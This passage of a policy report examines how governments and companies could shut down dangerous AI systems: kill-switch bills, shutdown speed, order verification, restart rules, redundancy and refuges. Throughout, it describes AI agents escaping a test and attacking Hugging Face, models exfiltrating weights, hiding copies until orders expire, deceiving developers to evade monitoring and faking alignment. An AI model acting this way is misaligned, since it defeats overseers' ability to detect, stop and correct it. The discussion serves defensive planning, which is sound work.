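Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense in an emergency, because otherwise an attacker that had deceived or captured the company's managers could keep running by having them file an appeal. But a mistaken order could last a week before anyone had to reconsider it.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earned $500 million a year from the system, or about $1.4 million a day, the fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. The government could also ask a court to compel the company to stop, but that would take time.

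### What the bill would miss

The triggers that involve sabotage and concealment do not require a death, so an order could come before serious harm. But an incident must already have happened, and the secretary might not hear about it for two weeks. An attacker that can copy its weights out in minutes would have left long before the reporting deadline.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A court might decide that agents that had escaped from a test were no longer part of it. But a model used only internally would still fall outside the bill, because the company doesn't offer it to anyone else. The secretary could close that gap by rule, since the bill lets the department update the definitions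 of covered companies and systems, though not the definition of an incident.

The order would go to the company that operates the model. Perez notes that it would not reach companies that supply computing or carry an agent's requests to other services. The department could therefore order a developer to shut down its own copies, but the bill would not help with a copy on someone else's server. Perez also notes that the bill sets no time limit or conditions for restarting.

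On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in January.

### Rival proposals

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could act before an incident, but they would have to predict a catastrophe and might have to defend the prediction in court.

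Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but leave its use to the companies. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the bill quickly. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

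If companies make the decision, engineers who understand the system can act without waiting for Washington. But a company loses revenue when it shuts a system down, and it may misread the danger, as OpenAI's responders did after the June alarm.

California's legislature passed a similar requirement, S.B. 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down training, the model, and every version of it they controlled, and would have required some operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown ability too. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

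The British proposal covers more of the physical equipment. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system inside it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the amendment, working with the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that more than ten MPs from several parties support it.

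The amendment covers several of the practical steps the American bill omits. Data centers would need equipment for carrying out an order, a secure channel for receiving it, and regular exercises to test both. If the minister believed an operator was about to disobey the regulations, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems. But the emergency has to involve an AI system available to many people in Britain or to operators of essential services. Read literally, that excludes a model a developer runs only for itself, as the American bill does.

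| Proposal | Who decides | What it could stop | When | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Homeland security secretary | A large company's released model | After a covered incident | In a House committee, 26 November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Commerce secretary | A company's AI development | On an imminent catastrophic risk | Sponsor outlined changes on 19 November 2026, without new text |
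| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | The developer | Its own model | When the developer chooses | Fast passage blocked, 16 September 2026 |
| S.B. 1047 (California) | The developer | Training, the model and versions it controls | On conditions the developer sets in advance | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| Amendment NC12 (UK) | A government minister | Data centers and AI systems in them | On reasonable belief in a catastrophic risk | Not yet considered by the Commons, 3 June 2026 |

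### How fast people have acted

In 2026, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs behind the Hugging Face attack, although they controlled every machine involved. This is some evidence of how quickly a developer can stop its own models.

In August OpenAI acted before any harm occurred, because it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. Perez reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated environments with limited network access. Development of the model continued. A partial pause like this causes little enough disruption that a company can order it on suspicion alone, but the model keeps running, and its safety depends on the isolation working.

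Outsiders may not learn about such pauses in time to judge them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had undone part of a model's training in February and frozen some of its training environments in April, neither of which it had announced at the time.

For a nationwide shutdown, the grounding of American air traffic on 11 September 2001 is a more useful precedent. The first hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. Just under an hour later, at about 9:42, after news of the Pentagon crash, Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the aviation authority's command center, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. It was his first day in that job, and nobody had ever given such an order. Controllers brought down about 4,500 aircraft, and American airspace was clear of civilian flights by 12:16 p.m., about two and a half hours after the order.

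Controllers were already tracking the aircraft and talking to pilots by radio, and the pilots were used to obeying them. Aircraft also have to land eventually, so the order only made crews do sooner what they had already prepared to do. Data center operators have no equivalent of a controller who talks to them all day. A government could come closer by keeping a register of sites, opening a permanent line to each and holding regular drills. It would also have to tell the person on duty beforehand that ordering a shutdown is part of the job.

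### Triggers that do not wait for a person

Automatic triggers are much faster than human orders. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. It works because everyone can measure a price and a needless halt does little damage.

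China fared worse with a rule, introduced in January 2016, that halted trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market at 7 percent. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. A visible limit may hasten the behavior it is meant to stop, and an AI attacker close to a known trigger might likewise strike early.

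A nuclear reactor shuts itself down when several sensors detect the same problem, and its control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds. But immediately afterwards the fuel still gives off about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the generators that powered their cooling. An automatic shutdown of a power grid or a cloud region would similarly be safe only if the systems needed afterwards kept working.

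AI operators could use automatic triggers where the signal is clear and stopping causes little disruption. For example, a firewall could cut off a test environment as soon as its traffic reached the internet. Unlike the exchanges, an AI company could keep secret the exact limit that sets off a shutdown. Suspicion of a hidden attacker is harder to measure, so people would have to decide on larger shutdowns.

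Perez proposes that, for certain dangerous actions, the law require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect, to give officials time to respond. A bank would hold a large transfer before settling it, and a storage company would keep deleted files recoverable. The delay would have to be longer than the response takes. If officials need six hours to confirm an attack and issue an order, a one-hour hold gives little protection. He would make exceptions where delay is itself dangerous, but an attacker would look for those first.

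### Deciding whom to order

Officials can't order a company to stop until they know whose model is responsible. During the Hugging Face attack, a government could have waited days to find out.

Uncertainty about the source of a crisis also changes what leaders do. In Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times and reported on in 2025, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. A government that blames a foreign power may turn to its armed forces and leave the machines running. An attacker could encourage this mistake by leaving evidence that points to another country.

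Leaders can first cancel stolen credentials, disconnect the affected networks and move essential services to manual control while investigators look for the source. These measures make sense whether the intruder is a criminal, a state or an AI.

RAND's 2025 recommendations on emergency preparedness for loss of control treat detecting an incident, escalating it and containing it as separate tasks. American law is weakest on escalation. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If lives are in imminent danger, developers must tell an authority within 24 hours. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the authority should do next, or ensures that it has the expertise or legal power to intervene.

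### Misuse by governments and intruders

A government with the power to stop AI systems could use it to punish a company it disliked or to silence a service its critics relied on. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an attack (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expects companies to do the minimum the rules require and stop competing on safety.

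The June order to Anthropic supports part of his worry, because the government never published the directive or its legal basis. But it issued that order without a kill-switch law, so refusing to pass one does not prevent improvised orders. A good law could restrict them by setting out what evidence officials need and who reviews it.

Perez wants each order to give reasons, name the activity to be stopped, limit the disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. The people affected should be able to seek review promptly. Under the British amendment, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and if officials closed a site themselves, the High Court could cancel their requirements or order compensation. Compensation could also help in a real emergency, because an operator who expects to be paid for a mistaken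 shutdown has less reason to resist.

If a shutdown order has a published expiry date, a copy of the attacker can stay hidden on a disk until the order expires. Officials would therefore need a quick way to renew the order while the search continued.

An intruder who could forge a shutdown order might begin by switching off the AI systems that defenders rely on, such as the one that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill would not give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers. An intruder who broke into the department therefore couldn't switch off every model from there, but might still send convincing orders. Companies would have to verify that an order was genuine and that its sender had authority to give it. Perez adds that this check must run independently of the AI system being stopped, which should not be able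 to judge or block the order.

Requiring several officials to approve an order protects against forgery and abuse, but defenders may be unable to act if one of them can't be reached. Suppose each official has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable and a 1 percent chance of approving a false order.

| Who must approve | Chance that a needed order fails | Chance that a false order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
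| One official alone | 10% | 1% |
| Both of two officials | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three officials | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree is better on both counts than relying on one, but only if the officials fail independently. They should work in different places, use different channels and belong to different institutions, so that a president or a minister cannot simply replace them together.

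### Deciding to restart

Restarting too early can undo a shutdown. OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July before the leaders responsible for detection understood how the agents were working together, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Under the British amendment, a data center could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent a recurrence. The American bill would have inspectors check that a system had stopped but does not specify who could approve a restart. Anthropic's June withdrawal went further in practice, since the government validated the fix before access returned. That test was manageable because the bypass the new filter had to block was already known. After a real attack, investigators would have to show that no copy remained, which is much harder.

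The company losing revenue, and the hospitals and utilities that depended on the system, would push harder every day for a restart. The engineers certifying that it was safe might work for that company. A restart rule could give the decision to inspectors with no financial interest and require them to bring back a few sites at a time, watching each for signs of the attacker before connecting the next. Essential services would need a fallback that works without AI in the meantime, or the inspectors would have to approve a restart before they had finished checking.

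## Dispersal and redundancy

Dispersal means spreading people, industry and command over many places, and redundancy means keeping several ways to do each essential task. Planners can use both to provide fallbacks for water, hospitals and government. Both also help against an attack of unknown kind, because most weapons act on particular places or equipment, and an attacker facing many of each has more to destroy.

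### A network that outlives its stations

The best-known analysis of dispersal began around 1960, when Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, was studying how American commanders could communicate after a Soviet nuclear attack. In an interview reprinted in CPS Reading Room's *Oral-History* (2024), he recalled that AT&T's long-distance network carried almost all military messages. RAND's simulations showed that missiles aimed at air bases would also destroy a few critical telephone switching points near the bases. Nearly all the other lines and stations would survive but be cut off from one another.

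Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, tested an alternative on a model of 324 stations arranged in an 18-by-18 grid. Any station could pass a message along any surviving route, so there was no center to destroy. He gave each station the same chance of being destroyed, then counted as survivors only the stations still connected to the largest surviving group.

Joining 324 stations takes at least 323 links. Baran found that a network with about three times that many withstood extremely heavy attacks. If half the stations were destroyed, most of the rest could still communicate with one another. Adding links beyond three or four times the minimum "buys little", he wrote, because the stations are then the limit. As damage increased, the network held up until it reached a sharp break-point and then broke up quickly, so its designers had to decide in advance how much damage it should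 survive.

The network could use cheap parts, because links that were out of service half the time did little harm when no stations were lost. An enemy would need 288 weapons, each with an even chance of destroying its target, to have a 90 percent chance of splitting a network across 32 links. Almost half the stations would still be in one working group afterwards, if that group had a hidden alternative command.

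Baran compared this flexible routing with the more common practice of assigning three separate backup routes to each pair of stations in advance. The fixed routes did much worse, even when stations and links were only slightly unreliable. If each route passes through ten stations and each station has an 80 percent chance of surviving, a given route has an 11 percent chance of surviving. The chance that at least one of the three survives is only 29 percent, although plenty of other routes probably remain. Similarly, a hospital with three approved suppliers has less secure supplies than one whose staff may buy from anybody who still has stock.

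### Networks with hubs

Most networks that people build for profit resemble an airline map, with a few hubs and many small places connected to them. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared a model of this kind of network with one in which every node had roughly the same number of links. Each model had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links.

| Nodes removed | Even network | Network with hubs |
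|---|---|---|
| 5% at random | Paths between the remaining nodes get longer | No change |
| The 5% with the most links | Much the same as random removal | Average path doubles in length |
| Point at which it breaks apart when the best-connected nodes go first | About 28% | About 18% |

Random failures rarely hit a hub, because nearly all nodes have few connections, but an attacker can target the hubs. On a map of the internet of that time, with 6,209 separately run networks, removing 2.5 percent of the networks at random had no effect on path length. Removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it, and removing about 3 percent in the same way, or some 190 networks, broke the map into pieces.

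Years of reliable service are therefore poor evidence that a system would survive an attack. But the study counts only connections on a map, so it leaves out private links and the new routes engineers build after an attack. Defenders could also target the same hubs to cut an attacker's communications.

Companies have good reasons to build hubs. In the model, the hub network had shorter paths than the even network with the same number of links, so it gave better connections for the same money. A planner who wants an even network usually has to pay for it or require it.

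### The arithmetic of layers

Redundancy works extremely well when failures are independent. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time all fail together only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). *On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran, 1962) states that added elements bring exponential gains only if a disturbance affects each one independently of the others.

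Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a flood or a bad software update. That cause occurs 1 percent of the time. The safeguards' other failures coincide about 0.07 percent of the time, so all three fail together about 1.1 percent of the time, eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Number of safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | All failures independent | 1% of failures share a cause | 10% of failures share a cause |
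|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

In the last column, the fourth and fifth safeguards add almost no protection. A planner with three safeguards would gain far more by removing most of the causes of failure they share than by adding more safeguards.

A shared cause of failure is often invisible from the outside. Hospitals with separate buildings, managers and generators may use the same security software, which is how one faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted hundreds of them in a morning. A bank may pay two AI companies to have a backup, without knowing that both rent machines from the same cloud provider. If a water company, a power company and the police all use one AI model to sort their security alerts, a message that fools the model could hide an attack from all three.

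### Separate teams that make the same mistakes

Different suppliers don't guarantee different failures. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work and ran each finished program on a million test cases.

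Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. By the researchers' own statistics, there would have been about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and the same California program failed on every one of them, though by chance the two would probably never have failed together.

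The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults turned up in at least two programs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

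The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may improve reliability less than a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Versions written by one model, or by models trained on much the same text, seem likely to share at least as many mistakes as the students' versions did.

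### Shared failures among AI safety methods

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. They compare seven methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. For example, a system might pretend to share its trainers' goals, its abilities might jump suddenly, or checking its work might be no easier than doing it.

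Three of the methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train models: people rate a model's answers, an AI rates them, or a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, so a company that used them together would have much less protection than three independent layers would give.

A more promising pair is debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Debate may expose a system that is pretending, which representation engineering may miss, but representation engineering doesn't depend on people being able to judge the system's work. Both could still fail if a model behaves well in training and then acts differently in new situations. Dung and Mai base these assessments on reasoning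 rather than experiments and call them exploratory.

They advise researchers to value a method that fails in unusual ways, even if it fails more often. Suppose a planner has a safeguard that fails 10 percent of the time and can add one of two others. The first fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the existing one also fails. The second fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the existing one. Both safeguards would fail together 5 percent of the time if the planner added the first, and 2 percent of the time with the second.

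### What governments did in the Cold War

In 1951 the Truman administration began using tax relief and loans to encourage companies to build new defense plants away from crowded industrial areas. A separation of ten or twenty miles was useful against bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima, but much less useful against hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952. The distance needed depends on the weapon's reach, so planners who don't know what weapon they will face can't tell how far apart to put sites.

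Missile submarines relied on hiding as well as distance. The first American one went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles, and by 1967 the navy had 41 of these submarines. The United States also kept bombers and land-based missiles, which survived by other means. Bombers had to take off before the attack arrived, and the land-based missiles sat in concrete silos. A Soviet invention that located every submarine would not have made the silos easier to destroy.

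The Pentagon had a reserve headquarters inside a mountain in Pennsylvania. From 1961 to 1990 the Strategic Air Command also kept an aircraft in the air at all times, carrying a general who could take over if the headquarters on the ground were destroyed. But submarines, bombers and reserve headquarters all needed to receive orders, so the loss of the telephone network that worried Baran could have disabled them all at once.

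Dispersal also made false alarms less dangerous. Bomber crews started their engines during the false alarms of June 1980 because aircraft on the ground could not survive an attack. Submarine crews had no such reason to hurry because their vessels were hidden at sea.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) applies Cold War lessons to competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as people at a fairly wide range of tasks and able to improve itself with little human help. Frelinger and Mueller argue that a race in which everyone expects the winner to dominate for good is dangerous, whether or not the expectation is right. In a RAND interview, *AGI Rideout* (2026), they add that fear of such dominance makes countries unpredictable and easy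 to misunderstand.

They propose instead that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster and keep options open without trying to win the race or slow it. The resilience measures include hardening, redundancy and dispersal, according to No News Is Not Good News' *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned review on a blog. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want data centers to stay vulnerable so that each state can sabotage a rival's project. Under the resilience plan, a state makes its own data centers hard to sabotage and has less to fear from a rival's project.

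The blog review objects that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself. If a rival's lead grew quickly enough, surviving the transition would only postpone defeat. This is a strong objection to a strategy meant to keep a country competitive, but it matters less for food stores or hand-operated pumps, which only have to keep people alive.

Rideout is meant for rival states, and it has a bigger problem as a defense against a misaligned AI. A country that scattered and hardened its data centers would protect them from foreign missiles, but it would also protect an AI attacker running on them. Scattering would also slow inspections, since 50 teams that could check 500 sites in ten days would need a hundred days to check 5,000. Barnett and colleagues list the opposite measure, gathering AI chips into a few declared data centers.

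A planner worried about both dangers could spread out the things people need, such as pumps, clinics and food stores, and keep the things only the attacker needs, such as the largest AI clusters, in a few places. Both sides need electricity and networks, so it is better to spread those out too, with a shut-off at every site that people there can operate by hand.

### What dispersal costs

Protecting against the loss of one plant takes less spare capacity when production is spread across more plants. If two plants supply a region and either must be able to do the whole job, the region has to build twice the capacity it needs. With five plants, any four of which suffice, it builds 125 percent of what it needs, and with eleven, any ten of which suffice, it builds 110 percent. But surviving the loss of half the plants takes twice the capacity however many there are, and many small plants usually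 cost more to build and staff than one large one.

Designing a new system adds to the expense. Living Internet's *Paul Baran Invents Packet Switching* quotes Baran's estimate that developing his network would cost up to $23.7 million in 1964 dollars, not counting nationwide installation. The blog review of Rideout doubts the claim that the strategy is relatively cheap, citing the capital spending, the less efficient use of computers and the engineers taken away from other work. Jackson's reason for accepting some of that expense is that, in a world where AI accidents are routine, even a small advantage in resilience could compound over the years into a decisive one.

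Dispersal is harmful for anything whose theft is worse than its loss. If one laboratory storing a dangerous pathogen has a 1 percent chance of a break-in each year, twenty such laboratories have an 18 percent chance of at least one. The weights of a powerful AI model and the keys that authorize robots carry the same risk, so they need a few well-guarded copies.

### Auditing independence

An auditor can start by listing, for one essential service, every way of providing it and what each way depends on. A town's water might look like this:

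| Way of supplying water | Energy | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pumps | Grid electricity | Remote-control system | Control-room staff |
| Standby pumps | Diesel from the town depot | Remote-control system | Control-room staff |
| Tanker trucks | Diesel from the town depot | Dispatch program at a cloud company | Contract drivers |

An attacker could defeat all three of the town's safeguards by disabling only the remote-control system and the depot. If the depot's pumps run on grid electricity, a long power cut alone would defeat all three. The auditor finds that out only by asking what the depot depends on, so the list has to include at least what the service's suppliers themselves depend on. The fix may be as cheap as a hand pump at the depot.

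The next step is to switch off a shared item and see what stops. These drills can disprove independence but can hardly ever prove it. One joint failure in a year of monthly drills would be strong evidence against independence. But to be 95 percent confident that three safeguards fail together less than once in 1,000 tries, the town would need about 3,000 trials without a joint failure, or 250 years of monthly tests. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no practical amount of testing can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

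An auditor who has found no shared cause of failure should still assume that some exist, and calculate with, say, a tenth of failures shared until there is reason to use less. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers already search systematically for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them. Auditors need to repeat their search whenever suppliers merge or several services adopt the same AI model. The list of shared causes would help an attacker find weak points, so it is safest on paper.

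### Attacks that reach everywhere at once

Baran's enemy had to use at least one weapon on each station, so every new station required another weapon. But an attacker who finds a software flaw in one machine can use it on every machine of the same kind with almost no extra effort, and a contagious pathogen copies itself as it spreads. Against either, a thousand identical sites may be little better than one. If an ordinary attack had an even chance of destroying each of 50 warehouses, independently, it would almost never destroy them all. If there is also a 1 percent chance of an attack that destroys every warehouse, the chance of losing all 50 is 1 percent, and adding another 50 would not change it.

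Using different systems protects against a flaw that every copy of a single system would share. Suppose every hospital uses one operating system, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a flaw that stops it everywhere. If half of them move to an unrelated system with the same chance of failing, there is about a 2 percent chance a year of losing half the hospitals and a 0.01 percent chance of losing all of them. The average loss is the same as before, but losing every hospital is a hundred times less likely, and the working hospitals can take patients from the others. An attacker able to find flaws in both systems would remove much of that benefit.

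Planners can also spread changes over time. If each update goes to 1 percent of machines first and to the rest a day later, operators may notice a faulty or malicious one before it reaches every machine. Urgent repairs would then reach most machines a day late, and an update designed to do nothing for a week would still get through.

Distance delays a pathogen only where people can stop travel before it arrives, which is easiest for communities that are already isolated. Distance would not help against a change to the air itself, like the one that could set Nielsen's imagined planet on fire.

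## Refuges and isolated populations

A few communities are so remote that an epidemic might never reach them, and some researchers want to build refuges that would be just as hard to reach. A hundred refuges of a hundred people each would hold about one person in 800,000, so they can do almost nothing for most people alive today. They are valuable because they make it more likely that someone would survive to rebuild.

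### What a refuge needs

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) describes what would make a refuge work. Isolation keeps the catastrophe out, and secrecy keeps out other survivors, who may be desperate or infected. Self-sufficiency lets the refuge stay closed. People should live there all the time, because a catastrophe might leave no time to travel there. They would also need seeds, tools and books for rebuilding, and a way to observe the outside world so that they know when to leave.

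The highest standard, in their view, is surface-independence, or complete isolation from the Earth's surface. A refuge could achieve this underground, underwater or in space, but it would have to supply its own food. Stored food takes up room. Growing plants improves the air, though it may make the refuge less independent of the surface. Chemical synthesis takes less energy than growing plants, but people may not enjoy eating the food it produces.

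The choice of food also affects how hard the refuge is to find. A person eats about 2,500 kilocalories a day, or an average of 120 watts. If crops grown under lamps turn 1 percent of the electricity into food and synthesis turns 10 percent, feeding 100 people would take 1.2 megawatts with lamps or 120 kilowatts with synthesis. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, and an underground refuge that cannot get rid of it will overheat. Baum and colleagues suggest piping the heat into the surrounding rock or running groundwater, or building the refuge in ice. An attacker could also look for a steady plume of warm water.

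### The smallest population that could recover

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, quotes two earlier views on how small a refuge could be. The economist Robin Hanson thought that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. Jason Matheny pointed out that fewer than 100 founders had populated the Americas and Polynesia. The founder figures come from genetics, which counts only people who left descendants, so the original groups may have been larger. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, put the minimum population at roughly 100 to 1,000 people, and also cite ecological estimates of 50 for the short term and 500 for the long term.

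Small populations lose genetic variety by chance. A group of N breeding people loses about 1/(2N) of its variety each generation, so 50 people lose 1 percent and 500 people lose 0.1 percent. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, a group that stayed at 50 would keep 67 percent of its variety and one that stayed at 500 would keep 96 percent. A group that starts at 50 and grows quickly loses much less.

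The balance of men and women matters as well. For this calculation, a group of M men and F women counts as

4 × M × F ÷ (M + F) people.

A submarine crew of 95 men and 5 women has an effective population size of only 19 because of its uneven sex ratio. Beckstead raises the same concern about submarines and government bunkers. One such bunker, Mount Weather in Virginia, began as an all-male facility.

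Even a healthy group of 100 people would take about 3,600 years to reach 8 billion at half a percent growth a year, or about 920 years at 2 percent. Matheny considered a delay of thousands of years a small setback compared with extinction.

### How often a refuge would make the difference

Beckstead doubts that there are many catastrophes in which a refuge would make a difference. A refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover in a way that survivors elsewhere could not. Some disasters are "overkill", because they would destroy the refuges too, and others are "underkill", because plenty of people would survive without any refuge. Refuges also offer little protection against environmental damage that lasts longer than people can stay inside.

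Beckstead reviewed the proposed catastrophes and found only two in which people in a refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and nuclear weapons cased in cobalt to make their fallout last for decades. He doubts both, because according to the public record nobody has built a cobalt bomb, and a pandemic would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. Those peoples know how to live without modern technology, and they serve as a refuge at no cost. Submarine crews and people in existing bunkers also serve as unplanned refuges, though usually only for months.

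Beckstead thinks refuges are more promising in scenarios where many people survive but food runs short or society collapses. A refuge would hold a tiny share of the world's remaining food and skills, but its people might be unusually well organized and safe from fighting over supplies.

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argues for refuges as protection against catastrophes from causes nobody has foreseen. Decision theory that works from a fixed list of possible outcomes cannot properly deal with such events. He borrows the idea of a safety barrier from engineering, where designers separate parts of a system so that one failure does not spread to the rest. He would apply it to people by always keeping crews in isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges.

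Beckstead replies that refuges are unsuited to the sudden disasters people have thought of, so the default assumption is that they would be unsuited to others. But his list includes only disasters people had already imagined, and Jebari is concerned with those nobody has. Beckstead's stronger point is that the same reasons seem to apply to unknown disasters, which could also be too large or too small for a refuge to matter.

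Turchin and Green think he underestimates the gap between "too small" and "too large", because more severe catastrophes are generally less likely. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that unprotected people could not survive anywhere, and a 0.1 percent chance of one that people in refuges could not survive either. Refuges would then help in nine out of ten disasters that would otherwise kill everyone. This reasoning suits asteroids and volcanoes better than an AI attacker, which can choose how severe its attack is. If its goal is to kill everyone, it has no reason to choose an attack that refuges would survive, unless it doesn't know about them.

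### Islands

Turchin and Green consider only a few of the world's roughly one million islands suitable as refuges. They want one far from shipping routes, preferably without an airport, with fertile land, a source of energy and high ground in case of tsunamis. Their favorite is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It lies about 3,000 kilometers from Réunion, and the round trip by ship takes 28 days. About 45 people live at its research station, and the archipelago has some 3,000 sheep. It has no large trees, so survivors might be unable to build ships to leave.

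New Zealand is also a refuge. Turchin and Green think its millions of people could maintain a mid-20th-century level of technology on their own and might repopulate the Earth within several centuries. But infected refugees could land at one of its many airports before the government closed the runways.

Islands protect people best from dangers that are long-lasting but not very intense. For short, violent catastrophes, Turchin and Green suggest adding an underground bunker or using the island as a harbor for a submarine carrying survivors.

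### What closed borders did in pandemics

Islands have served as refuges from disease. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod et al., 2008) compared 11 places. Four of them held every passenger and crew member under observation, for five days in American Samoa and seven in mainland Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia. All four delayed influenza or kept it out while the quarantine lasted. When it reached American Samoa in 1920, officials recorded no deaths from it. Neighboring Western Samoa lost 19 to 22 percent of its people, the worst toll recorded in the pandemic. Fiji and Tahiti released passengers who had no symptoms, and their quarantines failed.

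Isolation can also leave people vulnerable once it ends. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918-1919 influenza pandemic* (2013) found that later influenza epidemics killed more than 3 percent of the population on four extremely isolated islands, including Niue and Rotuma, but very few people in American Samoa and New Caledonia. The difference suggests that earlier exposure to influenza had protected people. Anyone leaving a refuge after many years might face the same danger from ordinary diseases.

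*Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) examines China and Western Australia as refuges during COVID-19. Neither is an island. China has the world's longest land border and was where the pandemic began, and Western Australia is connected by land to the rest of mainland Australia. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 7,153 in the state of Victoria. China had recorded 9 per 100,000 and the United States 19,553, although one independent source estimated 1,358 for China and 98,556 for the United States.

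Western Australia and China were both "open" refuges, which kept trading with the outside world under quarantine. Western Australia depends on exporting iron ore, and its economy stayed strong. Its border was closed for 697 days, and for most of that time people inside lived fairly normally, according to *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19*. The highly infectious Omicron variant then got in. The state ended its policy in March 2022, after extensive vaccination had made the virus less dangerous. China tried to keep the virus out, and by April 2022 a lockdown in Shanghai was causing food shortages.

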